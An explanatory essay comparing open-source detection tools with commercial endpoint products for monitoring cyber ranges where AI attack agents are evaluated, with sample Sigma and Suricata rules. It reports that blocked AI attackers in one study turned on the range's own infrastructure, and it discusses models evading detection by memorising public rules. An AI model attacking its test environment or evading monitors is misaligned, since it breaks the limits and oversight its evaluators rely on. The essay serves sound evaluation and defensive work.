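# Open-source detection stacks versus commercial endpoint products in AI test networks

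## What detection tools do in a test network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that runs real operating systems and services, where people can practise or measure attacks without harming anyone's real systems. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a short primer from the US standards institute, describes a range as an interactive copy of an organisation's local network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own traffic, web pages and email. Most of the uses it lists involve training and assessing people.

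Evaluators of AI models place an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and read the results) on one machine in a range, give it a goal such as administrative control of the whole network, and measure how far it gets. A run is one complete attempt on a freshly reset range.

A test run measures what an attacker can do to the network. To find out whether anyone would have noticed the attack, the network's builders have to install detection tools. They can use free ones whose rules anyone can read, such as Wazuh for hosts, Zeek and Suricata for network traffic, or Security Onion, which bundles several of them. Or they can license the closed products that many organisations run on their laptops and servers, from vendors such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne.

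### Why evaluators want detection in the range

The gap became obvious in April 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

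AISI got these numbers on ranges with no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model incurred no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. So AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks by itself once it had access. It could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

On a test network without detection tools, the lack of a penalty for being detected matters as much as the lack of the tools themselves. An attacker who risks discovery has reasons to go slowly and avoid some routes. On an unmonitored network, a noisy route is no riskier than a quiet one, so a run there is weak evidence of how far the same model would get when noise has consequences.

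AISI also had the more practical worry that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish the strongest models from each other. Within weeks, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the institute's second range, in 3 of 10, AISI reported in May. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The Last Ones still separated the leading models, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in only 3 of 10 attempts.

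Ghanem (2025) argued for monitored ranges before these results appeared, in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work building ranges. He started from the faults of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string hidden on a vulnerable server. These are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two strings, but nearly all of them run on Linux, their networks are flat (every machine can reach every other), and very few include good defensive monitoring. Ghanem thought the first thing to check was probably whether a model can avoid being caught by a monitoring system. He wanted ranges to have defensive tools installed much as a real organisation would install them, so that evaluators could measure whether an agent sets them off.

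To meet that requirement, AISI chose full virtual machines on its own physical servers, which gave it close control over the network. Most flag challenges run in containers, lightweight packages that start quickly but make it hard to host Windows or monitor a network realistically. Ghanem also expected defenders to learn from the logs of an AI agent's run what such an attacker looks like on their own networks. He said so few suitable ranges existed because the people who could build them were busy defending real systems, which he thought was probably a good thing.

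Ghanem argued about what to measure but gave no data on how much difference defences make. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides some, from experiments that set AI attackers against networks with and without an AI defender, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent. In one scenario, the defender increased the time to compromise from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes and cut the number of compromised hosts from 11 to 6. In the other, the attacker took over the undefended network but compromised no hosts when the defender was present. Using a SIEM (security information and event management system, which collects logs centrally and runs detection rules over them), the defender detected the intrusion in 32 minutes and contained it in 48.

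These figures show that an undefended range can overstate an attacker's abilities. They don't isolate the effect of detection tools, because this defender also removed malware and tightened firewalls. Based on runs with a different defending model, alias2-mini, the paper concludes that the quality of the defensive actions, rather than the mere presence of a defender, decides the outcome.

Some evidence also suggests that skill at attack and skill at evasion improve separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compares two OpenAI models on short, single-skill tasks. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Isolated tasks differ greatly from a monitored network, but an evaluator who scored only attack progress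 would have missed that evasion barely improved.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, among other routes, it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Tests on soft targets can't measure that ability. But a hardened network doesn't necessarily have full detection. Zero Energy, the harder range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), ran automated endpoint protection but, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), had no security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors and responds to alerts.

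### From sensor to response

Detection tools differ a great deal in how they look and what they cost, but nearly all of them implement some part of the same chain:

- A **sensor** is software that records activity. A host sensor notes things like program starts, logons and file changes. A network sensor reads a copy of the traffic.
- **Telemetry** is the raw record of events that sensors produce. At this stage nothing has judged any of it suspicious.
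- A **detection rule** is a written condition that raises an alert when telemetry matches it. Many rules carry a label from ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attacker tactics and techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Commercial products add statistical models that do the same job.
- An **alert** is the tool's report that an event or pattern looks hostile.
- A **response** is whatever someone or something then does about it: an analyst makes a phone call, an operator disconnects a machine, a product kills a process.

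Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products cover every step on a host, from recording to blocking. Some can also respond autonomously, blocking or isolating without an operator's rule or approval. Extended versions (XDR) combine host signals with signals from identity systems, email, cloud services and the network. A SIEM starts at the second step, using telemetry from whatever sensors its owner has.

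### Recorded, alerted, blocked

"The tool detected the attack" can mean at least three things. A step of the attack is *recorded* if the telemetry contains an event it produced, *alerted* if a rule or model then raised an alert on it, and *blocked* if a control stopped it before it took effect.

Suppose that in a run on a 32-step range, the tools record telemetry for 30 steps, raise alerts on 4, and block none. An evaluator could truthfully report that the tools covered 94% of the attack, detected one step in eight, or stopped none of it. An alert count also doesn't reflect timing. An alert at step 3 gives defenders time to act, while the same alert at step 31 mostly helps with the post-mortem.

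Real networks have the same gaps. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs authorised attacks on organisations that ask for them and publishes some of the lessons. In one exercise, the attacking team took over the organisation's entire Windows domain, and the defenders noticed nothing throughout the first phase. Much of the evidence was already in the organisation's data, but it had not led anyone to the intruders. CISA found that the defenders understood the full extent of the compromise only after they ran diagnostics on all their data sources, including host logs.

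Another organisation got one step further but still failed to stop its attackers. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports that the organisation's staff found evidence of the attackers' first activity, then failed to act promptly on malicious traffic through the zone between the internet and the internal network. CISA also faulted the organisation for relying too heavily on host-based EDR and having too little protection at the network layer. Neither case involved an AI attacker, but a test network that scores only alerts would not measure what went wrong in either.

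AISI set AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in one of its own staging environments, whose detection systems exactly mirrored those in production. It reported that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. This result doesn't show whether the system had recorded the activity. If it had, a better rule could have caught the activity; if not, the builder needed another sensor.

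A successful block makes detection harder to measure because it cuts the run short. If a product stops an attack at step 5, evaluators do not learn whether it would have detected steps 6 to 32. They can set many products to alert without blocking and so observe the later steps, but the network then no longer behaves like one where blocking is on. A block also does not always end the attempt. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers that were blocked widened their attack to the infrastructure of the range itself.

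### One event through two chains

A harmless event can show how open and closed tools differ. Suppose an administrator remotely starts a service, such as the nightly backup program, on a Windows server. Administrators do this all the time, but intruders who have stolen an administrator's password use the same function, so ATT&CK lists it as a technique called Service Execution. The event alone doesn't show whether an administrator or an intruder started the service.

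In an open-source stack, Zeek reads the traffic between the two machines and writes a line to a text log with the time, both addresses and, if the traffic is unencrypted, the name of the remote operation. On the server, Windows logs the administrator's network logon. If the builder has switched on process auditing, Windows also logs the start of the backup program and the system process that launched it. Wazuh's host sensor forwards the Windows entries to a central Wazuh server, which splits them into fields and compares them with its rules. If a rule matches, the Wazuh server stores an alert with the rule's number, a severity level and the original event.

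Anyone with access to the range can inspect each of these stages. If no alert appears, the evaluator can open the rule file and find, for instance, that the rule covers newly installed services but not the start of existing ones. She can then rewrite the rule and test it on the stored event, if the event was kept. By default, Wazuh keeps central copies only of events that raised alerts, so the builder has to turn on the full archive to keep the rest. If the archive is off and the range resets its hosts after every run, the evidence for "recorded but not alerted" is lost.

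In a commercial chain, the vendor's sensor on the server records much the same facts: which program started, what launched it, which account it ran under, and where the preceding connection came from. The sensor typically sends them to the vendor's cloud service, which uses rules, statistical models and information from other customers' networks to determine whether to raise an alert. The customer's console shows any alert with a severity, often an ATT&CK label and a diagram of the processes involved. In most products, the customer can also search the telemetry for as long as the contract allows.

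The vendor of a commercial product does not show customers why an alert did or did not fire. When an alert is missing, the sensor may have filtered out the event to save bandwidth, the models may have scored it as harmless, or the vendor may have put the backup program on a list of trusted tools. Customers can confirm or rule out the first possibility by searching the telemetry, but they usually cannot tell the other two apart.

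The closed chain is not necessarily a worse detector. A vendor that has watched the same backup program start on thousands of servers has good grounds to ignore it there and to raise an alert when an unfamiliar program starts in the same way. An open rule lacks that context unless someone writes it in. With either kind of tool, the builder also has to supply ordinary activity. If no simulated staff ever start a remote service for a legitimate reason, a crude rule that alerts on every remote service start will look flawless on the range, even though it would overwhelm a real SOC with false alarms.

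### Where Elastic sits

From here on, an "open stack" means a set of tools whose code or rules people can inspect and run without a vendor's service. A "commercial product" means a licensed EDR, XDR or SIEM whose detection logic is wholly or partly closed. Many installations fall between the two. Suricata can run paid rules. Rules in Sigma, a shared open format, can be converted into the query languages of several commercial SIEMs, and buyers of closed EDR products can usually add their own rules.

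Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch database, meets both definitions. It sells a SIEM and an EDR component, Elastic Defend, but it also publishes its detection rules, offers a free tier and lets users run the system on their own servers. Some protections need a paid subscription, and the endpoint component's source code is not public. Palmer and Chen, writing on the company's site, describe a laboratory range in which every virtual machine runs Elastic Agent (a sensor, not an AI agent), which collects data and, through Elastic Defend, protects the host. A range that uses Elastic Agent only to collect logs and runs the public rules is close to an open-source stack, but if Elastic Defend is set to block, the same range has an EDR product on every host. Readers of a test report therefore need to know which Elastic components were on, under which licence and in which mode.

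The choice of detection tools depends on what a test is meant to show. Commercial products are better suited to showing that a model would get caught in a typical company, because the defences in the range have to behave like the ones such companies run. To show that this year's model leaves fewer traces than last year's, testers need a tool that stays the same for a year and that other people can check, which favours open tools. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* includes both telemetry and reproducibility among its criteria for a good range, but a single choice of tools may not serve both equally well.

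## The case for open-source detection stacks

Builders who choose open tools mostly want to explain why one attack step raised an alert and another didn't. How much they can explain depends on what each tool records. No single tool covers a whole network, so most open stacks combine several.

### What each tool records and misses

Zeek (formerly Bro) reads a copy of the network's traffic and describes it in text logs. Each line of its connection log covers one connection, with the start time, both addresses and ports, the protocol, the duration and the number of bytes sent each way. Other logs cover activity such as web requests, name lookups and Windows remote procedure calls. Lines about the same connection share an identifier, so an evaluator who finds an odd connection can look up what happened inside it. Users can write detections in Zeek's own scripting language, but many builders use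 Zeek only for logging and another tool for alerts.

Zeek can't read encrypted content, but it still logs which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. It doesn't record activity inside a host or traffic that never reaches its sensor. In a virtual range, it's easy to miss traffic by accident, because two virtual machines on the same physical server can communicate over an internal switch that doesn't copy traffic to the sensor.

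Suricata reads the same kind of traffic copy but compares it with signatures, which are detection rules for network traffic. This signature raises an alert when any machine tries to connect to port 23 on the internal network. Telnet, an old remote-login service that sends passwords unencrypted, uses that port.

```
alert tcp any any -> $HOME_NET 23 (msg:"Telnet connection attempt"; flags:S; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
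```

The text before the brackets gives the action, the protocol and the direction. The text inside them gives the alert's message, the condition (a packet that opens a connection), an identifying number and a revision number. Most real signatures are longer and match particular bytes or protocol fields. Suricata also writes its own protocol logs, so it overlaps with Zeek, and it can drop matching traffic if the builder places it in the traffic's path. Like Zeek, it has trouble with encrypted traffic and traffic that isn't copied to it, and a signature matches only what its author anticipated.

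Wazuh is a common open-source choice for hosts. According to its documentation, its host sensor reads log files and Windows events, and can run authorised commands at intervals to collect facts such as free disk space. On the central server, decoders identify each log's type and extract its fields, and Wazuh then applies its rules to those fields.

In Wazuh 4, each rule is a short piece of XML with a number and a severity level. Wazuh's *Rules* gives the range as 0 (ignored) to 16 (severe attack). Rule 5716, for failed SSH logins, has level 5 and matches messages that begin with "Failed" or with a particular authentication error. Wazuh's *Change the rules* shows users how to copy this rule, raise its level to 7, and check the new level by mistyping a password on purpose.

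In Wazuh's *Rules classification*, level 3 covers authorised events such as successful logins, and Wazuh by default stores an alert for everything at level 3 or above. An evaluator who counts every Wazuh alert as a detection is therefore counting ordinary logins too, so a test report needs to state which level it used as the threshold.

A Wazuh rule can also trigger an active response, such as banning an address at the firewall, but only if an operator has configured it. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, treat this as a limitation, noting that open tools like Wazuh are rule-based and operator-driven and lack the autonomous-response layers of the leading commercial products. An evaluator who has to explain a blocked run may see it as an advantage, because every block traces back to a setting someone chose.

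Wazuh can only analyse what a host logs, and standard Windows logs leave out a lot. Wazuh's guide to detecting attacks on Active Directory, the Windows system that manages an organisation's accounts and permissions, includes steps to install Sysmon and add rules for its events. Sysmon is a free Microsoft sensor that logs process starts and network connections in more detail than the standard logs, but its Windows version is closed source. A nominally open stack therefore often relies on a closed component to collect its data.

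Elastic's database, Elasticsearch, stores events from any of these sensors as structured documents. The Elastic Common Schema gives equivalent fields the same name so that one query can search them all. Most Elastic detection rules are saved queries that run on a schedule. One of Elastic's query languages can also match a sequence of events, such as a remote logon followed within a minute by a new service on the same host. Palmer and Chen report that the company's published collection has about 1,500 rules. Elastic can only search what a sensor has sent, and a scheduled query can miss an event that arrives after its search window has closed.

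Security Onion saves builders the work of connecting these tools. It is a free distribution that packages Zeek, Suricata, packet capture and Elastic's storage behind one web console, where analysts can also manage Suricata signatures and Sigma rules. Its detections depend on its components, which can change between versions. Version 2.4 replaced Wazuh with Elastic's host sensor, so two ranges that both ran Security Onion may have collected quite different host telemetry.

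### How a Sigma rule becomes a query

Zeek, Suricata, Wazuh 4 and Elastic each have their own rule language. Sigma is a shared format for rules that search logs, and a converter translates each rule for the system that will run it. A Sigma rule needs at least a log source and a detection, according to Swan's *What Are SIGMA Rules*. The log source identifies the kind of log to search. The detection contains one or more selections (sets of field values to match) and a condition that combines them with "and", "or" and "not".

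Suppose an administrator schedules the nightly backup from the command line, using the Windows program schtasks.exe. This is routine work, but intruders schedule tasks too, so that their programs survive a restart. A short Sigma rule for it could look like this:

```yaml
title: Scheduled task created from the command line
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
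    Image|endswith: '\schtasks.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: '/create'
  filter:
    User|contains: 'svcbackup'
  condition: selection and not filter
level: low
```

The selection matches when both of its lines are true: the program's path ends in schtasks.exe and its command line contains the option for creating a task. The filter describes the account that normally schedules backups, and the condition excludes it. The words after the vertical bars are modifiers, which change how the comparison works. A converter such as pySigma turns the rule into roughly this query for Elasticsearch:

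```
process.executable:*\\schtasks.exe
AND process.command_line:*\/create*
AND NOT user.name:*svcbackup*
```

The converted query keeps the original logic but uses three new field names and replaces the modifiers with wildcards. It no longer names the log source, because the converter used that to choose the field names, so somebody still has to point the query at the right logs.

Nextron Systems' *Demystifying SIGMA Log Sources* (2023) points out that a newcomer can't tell from the log source "process_creation" whether a Sigma rule needs Sysmon's event 1 or the Windows security log's event 4688. Both record a program starting, but the Windows event leaves out the command line unless an administrator has turned on a separate setting. On a range that relies on the Windows event without that setting, a converted query that checks the command line runs without errors but never matches anything.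 To help, Nextron announced guides, stored alongside the main Sigma rules, that explain what each log source is and how to collect it.

The effect of an empty field depends on how the rule uses it. If the command line is missing, no scheduled task raises an alert, and the attacker looks stealthy. If the user name is missing, the exclusion stops working and the rule fires on every nightly backup, which makes the tool look noisy. Both results would reflect the evaluator's own logging settings.

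Field names cause similar trouble. DataBee's *Sigma to OCSF translation in Sigma Detections* describes conversion to another common schema, where one Sigma field can correspond to several places in an event, so the system checks each in turn. A converter that checks only one place will miss values stored in the others.

The beta of Wazuh 5, which adopts Sigma's format with some additions, is stricter. According to the new edition of Wazuh's *Rules*, the detection engine checks every field name against Wazuh's own schema and rejects any rule that uses an unknown one, to prevent rules that appear active but can never match. This catches misspellings and unconverted names, but not valid fields that the range never fills.

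Wazuh 5 also treats the log source as a label and doesn't use it for matching, so an imported rule may match events that its author relied on the log source to exclude.

Sometimes the target system lacks an operation that the rule needs. Many Windows programs accept an option after either a slash or a hyphen, and Sigma's windash modifier covers the variants. According to Kaspersky's documentation, its endpoint sensor accepts Sigma rules but doesn't support windash, so a rule that depends on it would need rewriting to run there.

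An evaluator who reports only that she "ran the Sigma rules" leaves out the converter, the field mapping and the logging settings, which do much to determine the result. The easiest safeguard is to create a harmless scheduled task on the range before each series of runs and check that it triggers an alert.

### What open tools offer a range builder

Dreadnode, a company that develops AI attackers and defenders, has published *DreadGOAD*, an example of the kind of test network that supporters of open tools have in mind. It is a heavily modified version of Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a deliberately vulnerable Windows network that the security company Orange Cyberdefense made for practising attacks. The full lab has five virtual machines in three domains, with more than 50 intentional vulnerabilities. Scripts can build it on six platforms, from a desktop virtualisation program to Amazon's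 cloud, and extensions add components such as Wazuh or an Elastic stack.

Orange Cyberdefense's *wazuh* documents the extension in the original project. The extension adds one machine for the Wazuh server, puts a host sensor on all the domain computers, and loads community rules from a group named SOCFortress. A single command installs it once the lab exists. A second laboratory can therefore get both the targets and the monitoring from public scripts, without a licence key. Neither project's documentation gives detection results, so they are evidence that a monitored open range is easy to build and copy, but not of how much it detects.

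Supporters would probably argue first that outsiders can read the rule behind every alert. This mainly benefits readers of a test report. Suppose a range owner claims that her tools detected lateral movement, an attacker's move from one machine to another. Readers can check the rule to judge whether it matched something specific to the attack or would have fired on any administrator's remote login. With a closed product, they have to trust the vendor.

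Palmer and Chen's table for their Elastic range lists the rule that should fire at each of seven attack steps and the trace it should find. For the scheduled-task step, the trace is either the start of schtasks.exe with its create option or Windows event 4698, which records the new task. Two of the seven rules are custom. Readers can look up the other five in Elastic's public repository and disagree with them. But the table lists expected detections rather than measured ones, so readers would still have to run the attack to learn whether the rules work.

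Tracing alerts to their rules takes some care even when the rules are open. Wazuh 5 gives a rule a new random identifier when a user creates it, so two laboratories that import the same Sigma rule will see different identifiers on their alerts. To match the alerts, they have to compare a separate field that preserves the original Sigma identifier.

An open stack can also run without internet access. This matters more when the attacker is an AI agent, because the range's owner has to secure every permitted outbound connection. Palmer and Chen's range includes a Linux machine with a working backdoor, so they had to isolate it from the internet, but their sensors had to reach Elastic's cloud service. They blocked all outbound traffic except to a few named addresses. Running Elastic on the range's own servers would remove the need for those exceptions, although Palmer and Chen say that the cloud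 version unlocks the product's most advanced features.

Wazuh needs only limited internet access. Its *Architecture* document, written for version 5, lists what requires outbound connections: installation and upgrades, updates to rules and threat data, and a database that matches IP addresses to locations. A builder can install and update everything, then disconnect the range from the internet and keep detecting with the rules already installed. Those rules will slowly go out of date, but a fixed rule set makes results easier to compare over time.

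Supporters also value being able to rescore old telemetry. Evaluators who kept the raw traffic from a run can feed it through Suricata with newer signatures, and they can run new Elastic queries over stored events. They can then correct a faulty rule without repeating an expensive run, or check whether a newly published rule would have caught last year's attacker.

Rescoring a stored run with a new rule can't detect an event that no sensor recorded. It also can't show what the attacker would have done if the alert had led someone to disconnect a machine at step 4, because the stored run continues to step 5.

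Storage formats also change. In an August reply to Martin's *Request for Information Regarding Wazuh Version 5 Capabilities and Official Release Details* (2026) on the Wazuh mailing list, Olamilekan Abdullateef Ajani wrote that 4.14.7 was the latest stable release and version 5 was still in beta. He added that users can't upgrade an existing installation to version 5 or move indexed data across, because version 5 organises data differently. An evaluator who wants to rescore Wazuh runs in a few years should keep the original logs as well as the database.

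Simple retention settings can also rule out rescoring. Defence Cyber Marvel 2026, a UK Ministry of Defence exercise with more than 5,000 virtual systems, gave each of 40 defending teams Elastic's full set of published rules. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* reports that this part of the system took in 800,000 events per second at peak. To limit storage costs, it deleted data after ten days. That was long enough for a five-day exercise, but an evaluator with the same setting would have nothing to rescore a year later.

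### What the licences let a publisher release

A range is only as easy to copy as its most restrictive component. The main rule collections are fairly permissive, though their conditions differ.

| Rule collection | Licence | What a publisher can release |
|---|---|---|
| Main Sigma repository | Detection Rule License 1.1 | Original or modified rules, with the author's name, the licence and a note of any changes. Alerts from the rules must also credit the author. |
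| Elastic's published rules | Elastic License 2.0 | Original or modified rules, with notices intact. The licence forbids offering the software to others as a hosted or managed service. |
| Emerging Threats Open (free Suricata signatures) | Mostly BSD, some older signatures GPLv2 | Original or modified signatures, with the licence text. Modified GPL signatures must stay under the GPL. |
| Wazuh 4 rules | GPLv2 | Original or modified rules, under the same licence. |

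For most test reports, this means evaluators can publish the exact rules they ran, including their own changes. The Sigma licence has an easily overlooked condition that anyone who releases a file of alerts from a run must keep the rule writers' names in it, where the rules supply them. An organisation that sells access to its monitored range should first check whether Elastic's hosting restriction applies. Paid Suricata signatures come under commercial terms, so evaluators who use them can't simply pass them on.

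DreadGOAD's code is licensed under GPL version 3 or later, which lets anyone publish a modified range as long as the modified code carries the same licence. But the Windows machines in Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)* run on free trial copies that last 180 days, after which the user has to enter a licence on each server or rebuild the lab. Microsoft doesn't allow others to redistribute Sysmon either. People can therefore freely share the code that builds the range, but each new user has to download the Microsoft parts and may get newer versions than the original evaluators had.

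### Whether public rules spoil the test

Anyone can read open-source detection rules, including attackers. A Sigma rule lists the program names and options it matches, and the repositories that hold such rules are the kind of public text that language models are trained on. A model that has memorized a rule could avoid triggering it, so the run would produce few alerts. The evaluator might then conclude that the model is good at evading detection in general, when it had only memorized the rules used on one range.

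Supporters of open tools reply that real attackers can read the rules too. Many organisations run the same public rules, so if a model knows them, that knowledge is part of the threat the range should measure. I think this reply works if the range represents a network defended by public rules. It is much weaker if the range represents a company with a closed EDR product, whose detection logic the model can't have read in the same way. In that case, a run that triggers no Sigma alerts might be little evidence of whether the model would get caught.

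Evaluators can also run private rules alongside the public ones, though this makes the stack less open because outsiders can't check the private rules. Evaluators can partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of those rules before the test, and the rules themselves once new ones have replaced them. Readers can then confirm that nobody changed the rules after seeing the results. The private rules also have to be out of the attacker's reach during the run. GOAD's extension puts the Wazuh server on the lab's own network, which is convenient for practice but a poor place to keep private rules.

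Stored telemetry also lets evaluators write new rules after the run, so the model can't have read them. But someone who has studied a run may write rules that fit it too well, so rule writers would need to work without seeing the run they are going to score.

DreadGOAD's variant generator copies a lab with randomised machine and account names while preserving every attack path, so a model can't rely on names memorised from a public walkthrough. The generator doesn't rewrite detection rules, so a Sigma rule about schtasks.exe is the same in every variant.

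Some evidence suggests that detection logic can remain useful after it is published, though this evidence concerns human attackers. Garside reports that Elastic switched off memory scanning in its own endpoint product for the training exercise Defence Cyber Marvel because it found most of the attacking teams' implants, the programs they left running on compromised machines. Elastic publishes many of its signatures for malware in memory. If those signatures accounted for many of the detections, then skilled attackers were caught by logic they could have looked up. But Garside was writing for the vendor, gives no counts, and says that nobody uses their best exploits in a training exercise.

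Keeping detection rules secret doesn't guarantee detection, as AISI found with the commercial alerting system in its staging environment. Irregular's evasion scores don't separate knowledge of particular rules from other skills, so they can't show whether models use public rules to evade detection.

A direct test would run the same model many times on two otherwise identical ranges, one with published rules and one with private rules of similar quality. Similar quality is hard to establish, because a private rule that catches more may simply be a better rule. Evaluators could check this by first running both sets against scripted attacks, which can't draw on prior knowledge of either set.

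The problem is likely to be worst in comparisons between generations of models, where open tools otherwise have their clearest advantage. A newer model's training data may include rules that didn't exist when the older model was trained. If alerts from the published rules fall from one model to the next while alerts from the private rules stay level, the newer model has probably learned the published rules rather than become stealthier.

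## The case for commercial endpoint products

Supporters of commercial endpoint products argue that a test range without them may lack a defence that an attacker would meet in practice, because many organisations run these products and some can lock an attacker out automatically. A closed product also keeps most of its detection logic out of a model's training data, but this is a weaker argument for including one.

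### How Microsoft Defender XDR is built

Microsoft Defender XDR combines several products. Defender for Endpoint puts a sensor on each host, and Defender for Identity puts one on the domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and permissions on a Windows network. Others cover email and cloud applications. They all send telemetry to the customer's tenant, a private area within Microsoft's cloud service.

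Customers can set policies for each host, including attack surface reduction rules that each cover one risky kind of behaviour. One rule covers attempts to read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. Another covers programs started through the remote administration tools PsExec and WMI. An operator can usually set a rule to block the behaviour, log it without blocking, warn the user and allow an override, or do nothing.

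Microsoft's security baseline for Defender for Endpoint has more than 100 settings. Prinos and Brush point out that even if each could only be on or off, they would allow more than 10^30 configurations. They also cite Microsoft's advice to introduce the rules by first logging without blocking, watching the false positives for 30 days, and exempting the business applications that trigger rules by mistake, and only then starting to block. Two companies with the same licence can therefore have quite different defences.

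A policy of this kind checks one step at a time, while the cloud service also correlates steps. Suppose someone signs in to an employee's account from an unfamiliar country, and an hour later the account opens files on a dozen servers that the employee has never used. Either event could be innocent, since the employee may be travelling or covering for a colleague. Defender can combine the two events, along with any related signals from email or other hosts, into a single incident that looks much more suspicious than either event alone.

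If the evidence is strong enough, a feature called automatic attack disruption acts on the incident without waiting for an operator. Microsoft lists these actions among others:

- Contain a user. Protected machines limit what the account can reach, including files and network connections. The account itself stays valid in the company's directory.
- Disable a user. This suspends the account in the directory. For accounts in Active Directory, it depends on domain controllers that run the Defender for Identity sensor.
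- Contain a device or an address. Protected machines stop communicating with a suspicious device. A preview feature does the same for malicious addresses that belong to devices without a sensor.
- Isolate a device. This feature, also in preview, cuts a compromised machine off from most of the network for a limited time but keeps its connection to the security services.

Here Microsoft supplies the decision logic as well as the automatic responses, which many tools let customers write themselves. The logic combines graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, which Microsoft trains and tunes on telemetry, threat intelligence and past incidents at its customers. Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually and keeps evaluating them. The logic that protects a customer can therefore change without any action by the customer.

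Microsoft says it keeps confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. That figure describes precision, the share of detections that are correct, not the share of attacks that the product stops. If 1,000 companies were attacked and the product contained one account at each of 100 companies, 99 of them correctly, its precision would be 99% even though it acted on fewer than one attack in ten. A high threshold makes sense for a product that can lock out a company's staff, but it may also make the product act late or not at all.

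### What an operator can see and change

An evaluator who installs Defender XDR in a range gets about the same view as any other customer. She can inspect and adjust the policies in detail, but has much less control over the parts that Microsoft runs.

| Part of the product | What the operator can see | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Host sensor | Searchable telemetry, though incomplete for some events | Which hosts run it |
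| Policies | Which rule fired, and on which program | The mode of each rule, and its exemptions |
| Cloud analysis | The resulting alerts | Some inputs, such as whether hosts send suspicious files to the cloud |
| Correlation | The incident and a graph of the accounts and devices involved | Little of the logic that links signals |
| Autonomous response | Each action and its current status | The automation level, and which accounts, devices and addresses are exempt |

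The telemetry is incomplete partly because Microsoft designed it for analysts, who have a lot to read and rarely need repeated warnings. Prinos and Brush explain that, for attack surface reduction rules, the search tool reports each process at most once an hour. This limit is a problem for an evaluator who is counting blocks and needs every event.

According to Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, attack disruption is on by default once a customer meets its prerequisites, and it can handle more threats automatically as the customer connects more tools and data. Some of the prerequisites don't involve hosts. Microsoft's setup guide lists mailboxes in its Exchange Online service and logs of certain mailbox events, such as changes to inbox rules. A range with no email can't supply those signals, and a range without identity sensors on its domain controllers can't show what happens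 when Defender disables an Active Directory account. If a test report records only that Defender XDR was installed, readers can't tell which automatic actions could have occurred.

Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* says that when the feature acts, operators can follow the risk and containment status on the incident page, both during the process and afterwards. The page carries an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner, and operators can undo any of the actions.

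Some incident titles collected through Microsoft's API also end with "(attack disruption)". Microsoft adds these words to incidents that it expects to disrupt, so evaluators shouldn't count them as successful blocks. The record of actions is a better source for that count.

Operators can't see the reasons for a containment decision, but they can exempt particular users, devices and addresses. Microsoft explains how to exempt a whole range of addresses but advises against it because exemptions weaken protection. An evaluator might exempt the account from which every run starts so that runs last longer, but she would then be testing a configuration that most customers don't have.

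Prinos and Brush attribute user containment to Automated Investigation and Response (AIR), which customers control through an automation level, but Microsoft lists the same action under automatic attack disruption. An evaluator who lowers the automation level to get a range without autonomous response should therefore check that containment has stopped.

CrowdStrike's Falcon and SentinelOne's Singularity both have a sensor on the host, a cloud console and policies that customers set. Falcon customers can set separate thresholds for when its machine-learning models raise an alert and when they block. SentinelOne does more of its analysis on the host than Falcon does, and its customers can choose between a mode that only detects and one that also responds. Prinos and Brush say that both products, like Defender, have autonomous layers whose decision logic customers can't inspect, but that the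 amount of control varies by vendor. They tested only Defender and leave open whether their findings apply to the others.

### The argument from fidelity

Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool called NodeZero. They present their work as the next step towards realism. Researchers began with simulated networks, then added real attack tools, and more recently gave AI defenders open-source detection tools to configure. Each step made the test more like a real company's network, but they think the latest still leaves out something important.

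Neither Wazuh nor Velociraptor, a program that searches hosts for evidence of an attack, has an equivalent to the vendor's autonomous layer. Prinos and Brush conclude that a range built only on such tools can't capture the problems of defending a modern company, where an AI defender has to work alongside a second automated system that it doesn't control.

The paper is about AI defenders, so applying its argument to AI attackers takes an extra step. Suppose an AI attacker has stolen an employee's password. On a range with Wazuh, the account keeps working until an operator or a preconfigured response disables it. On a range with Defender, every protected machine may start refusing the account mid-attack. The attacker then has to find another account or route, and the evaluator learns whether the model can recover. On the Wazuh range, the evaluator might credit the same model with a complete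 takeover that it wouldn't have managed against Defender.

The two layers also cover different parts of an attack. The operator's rules in Prinos and Brush's experiments dealt with single steps, such as the theft of credentials from memory. The autonomous layer responded to patterns across a session, mostly when the attacker moved between machines or collected data. In seven of the eight trials, this layer accounted for most of the blocks Defender recorded. A range builder who copied only the operator's rules into an open stack would have left out most of the blocking in those seven trials.

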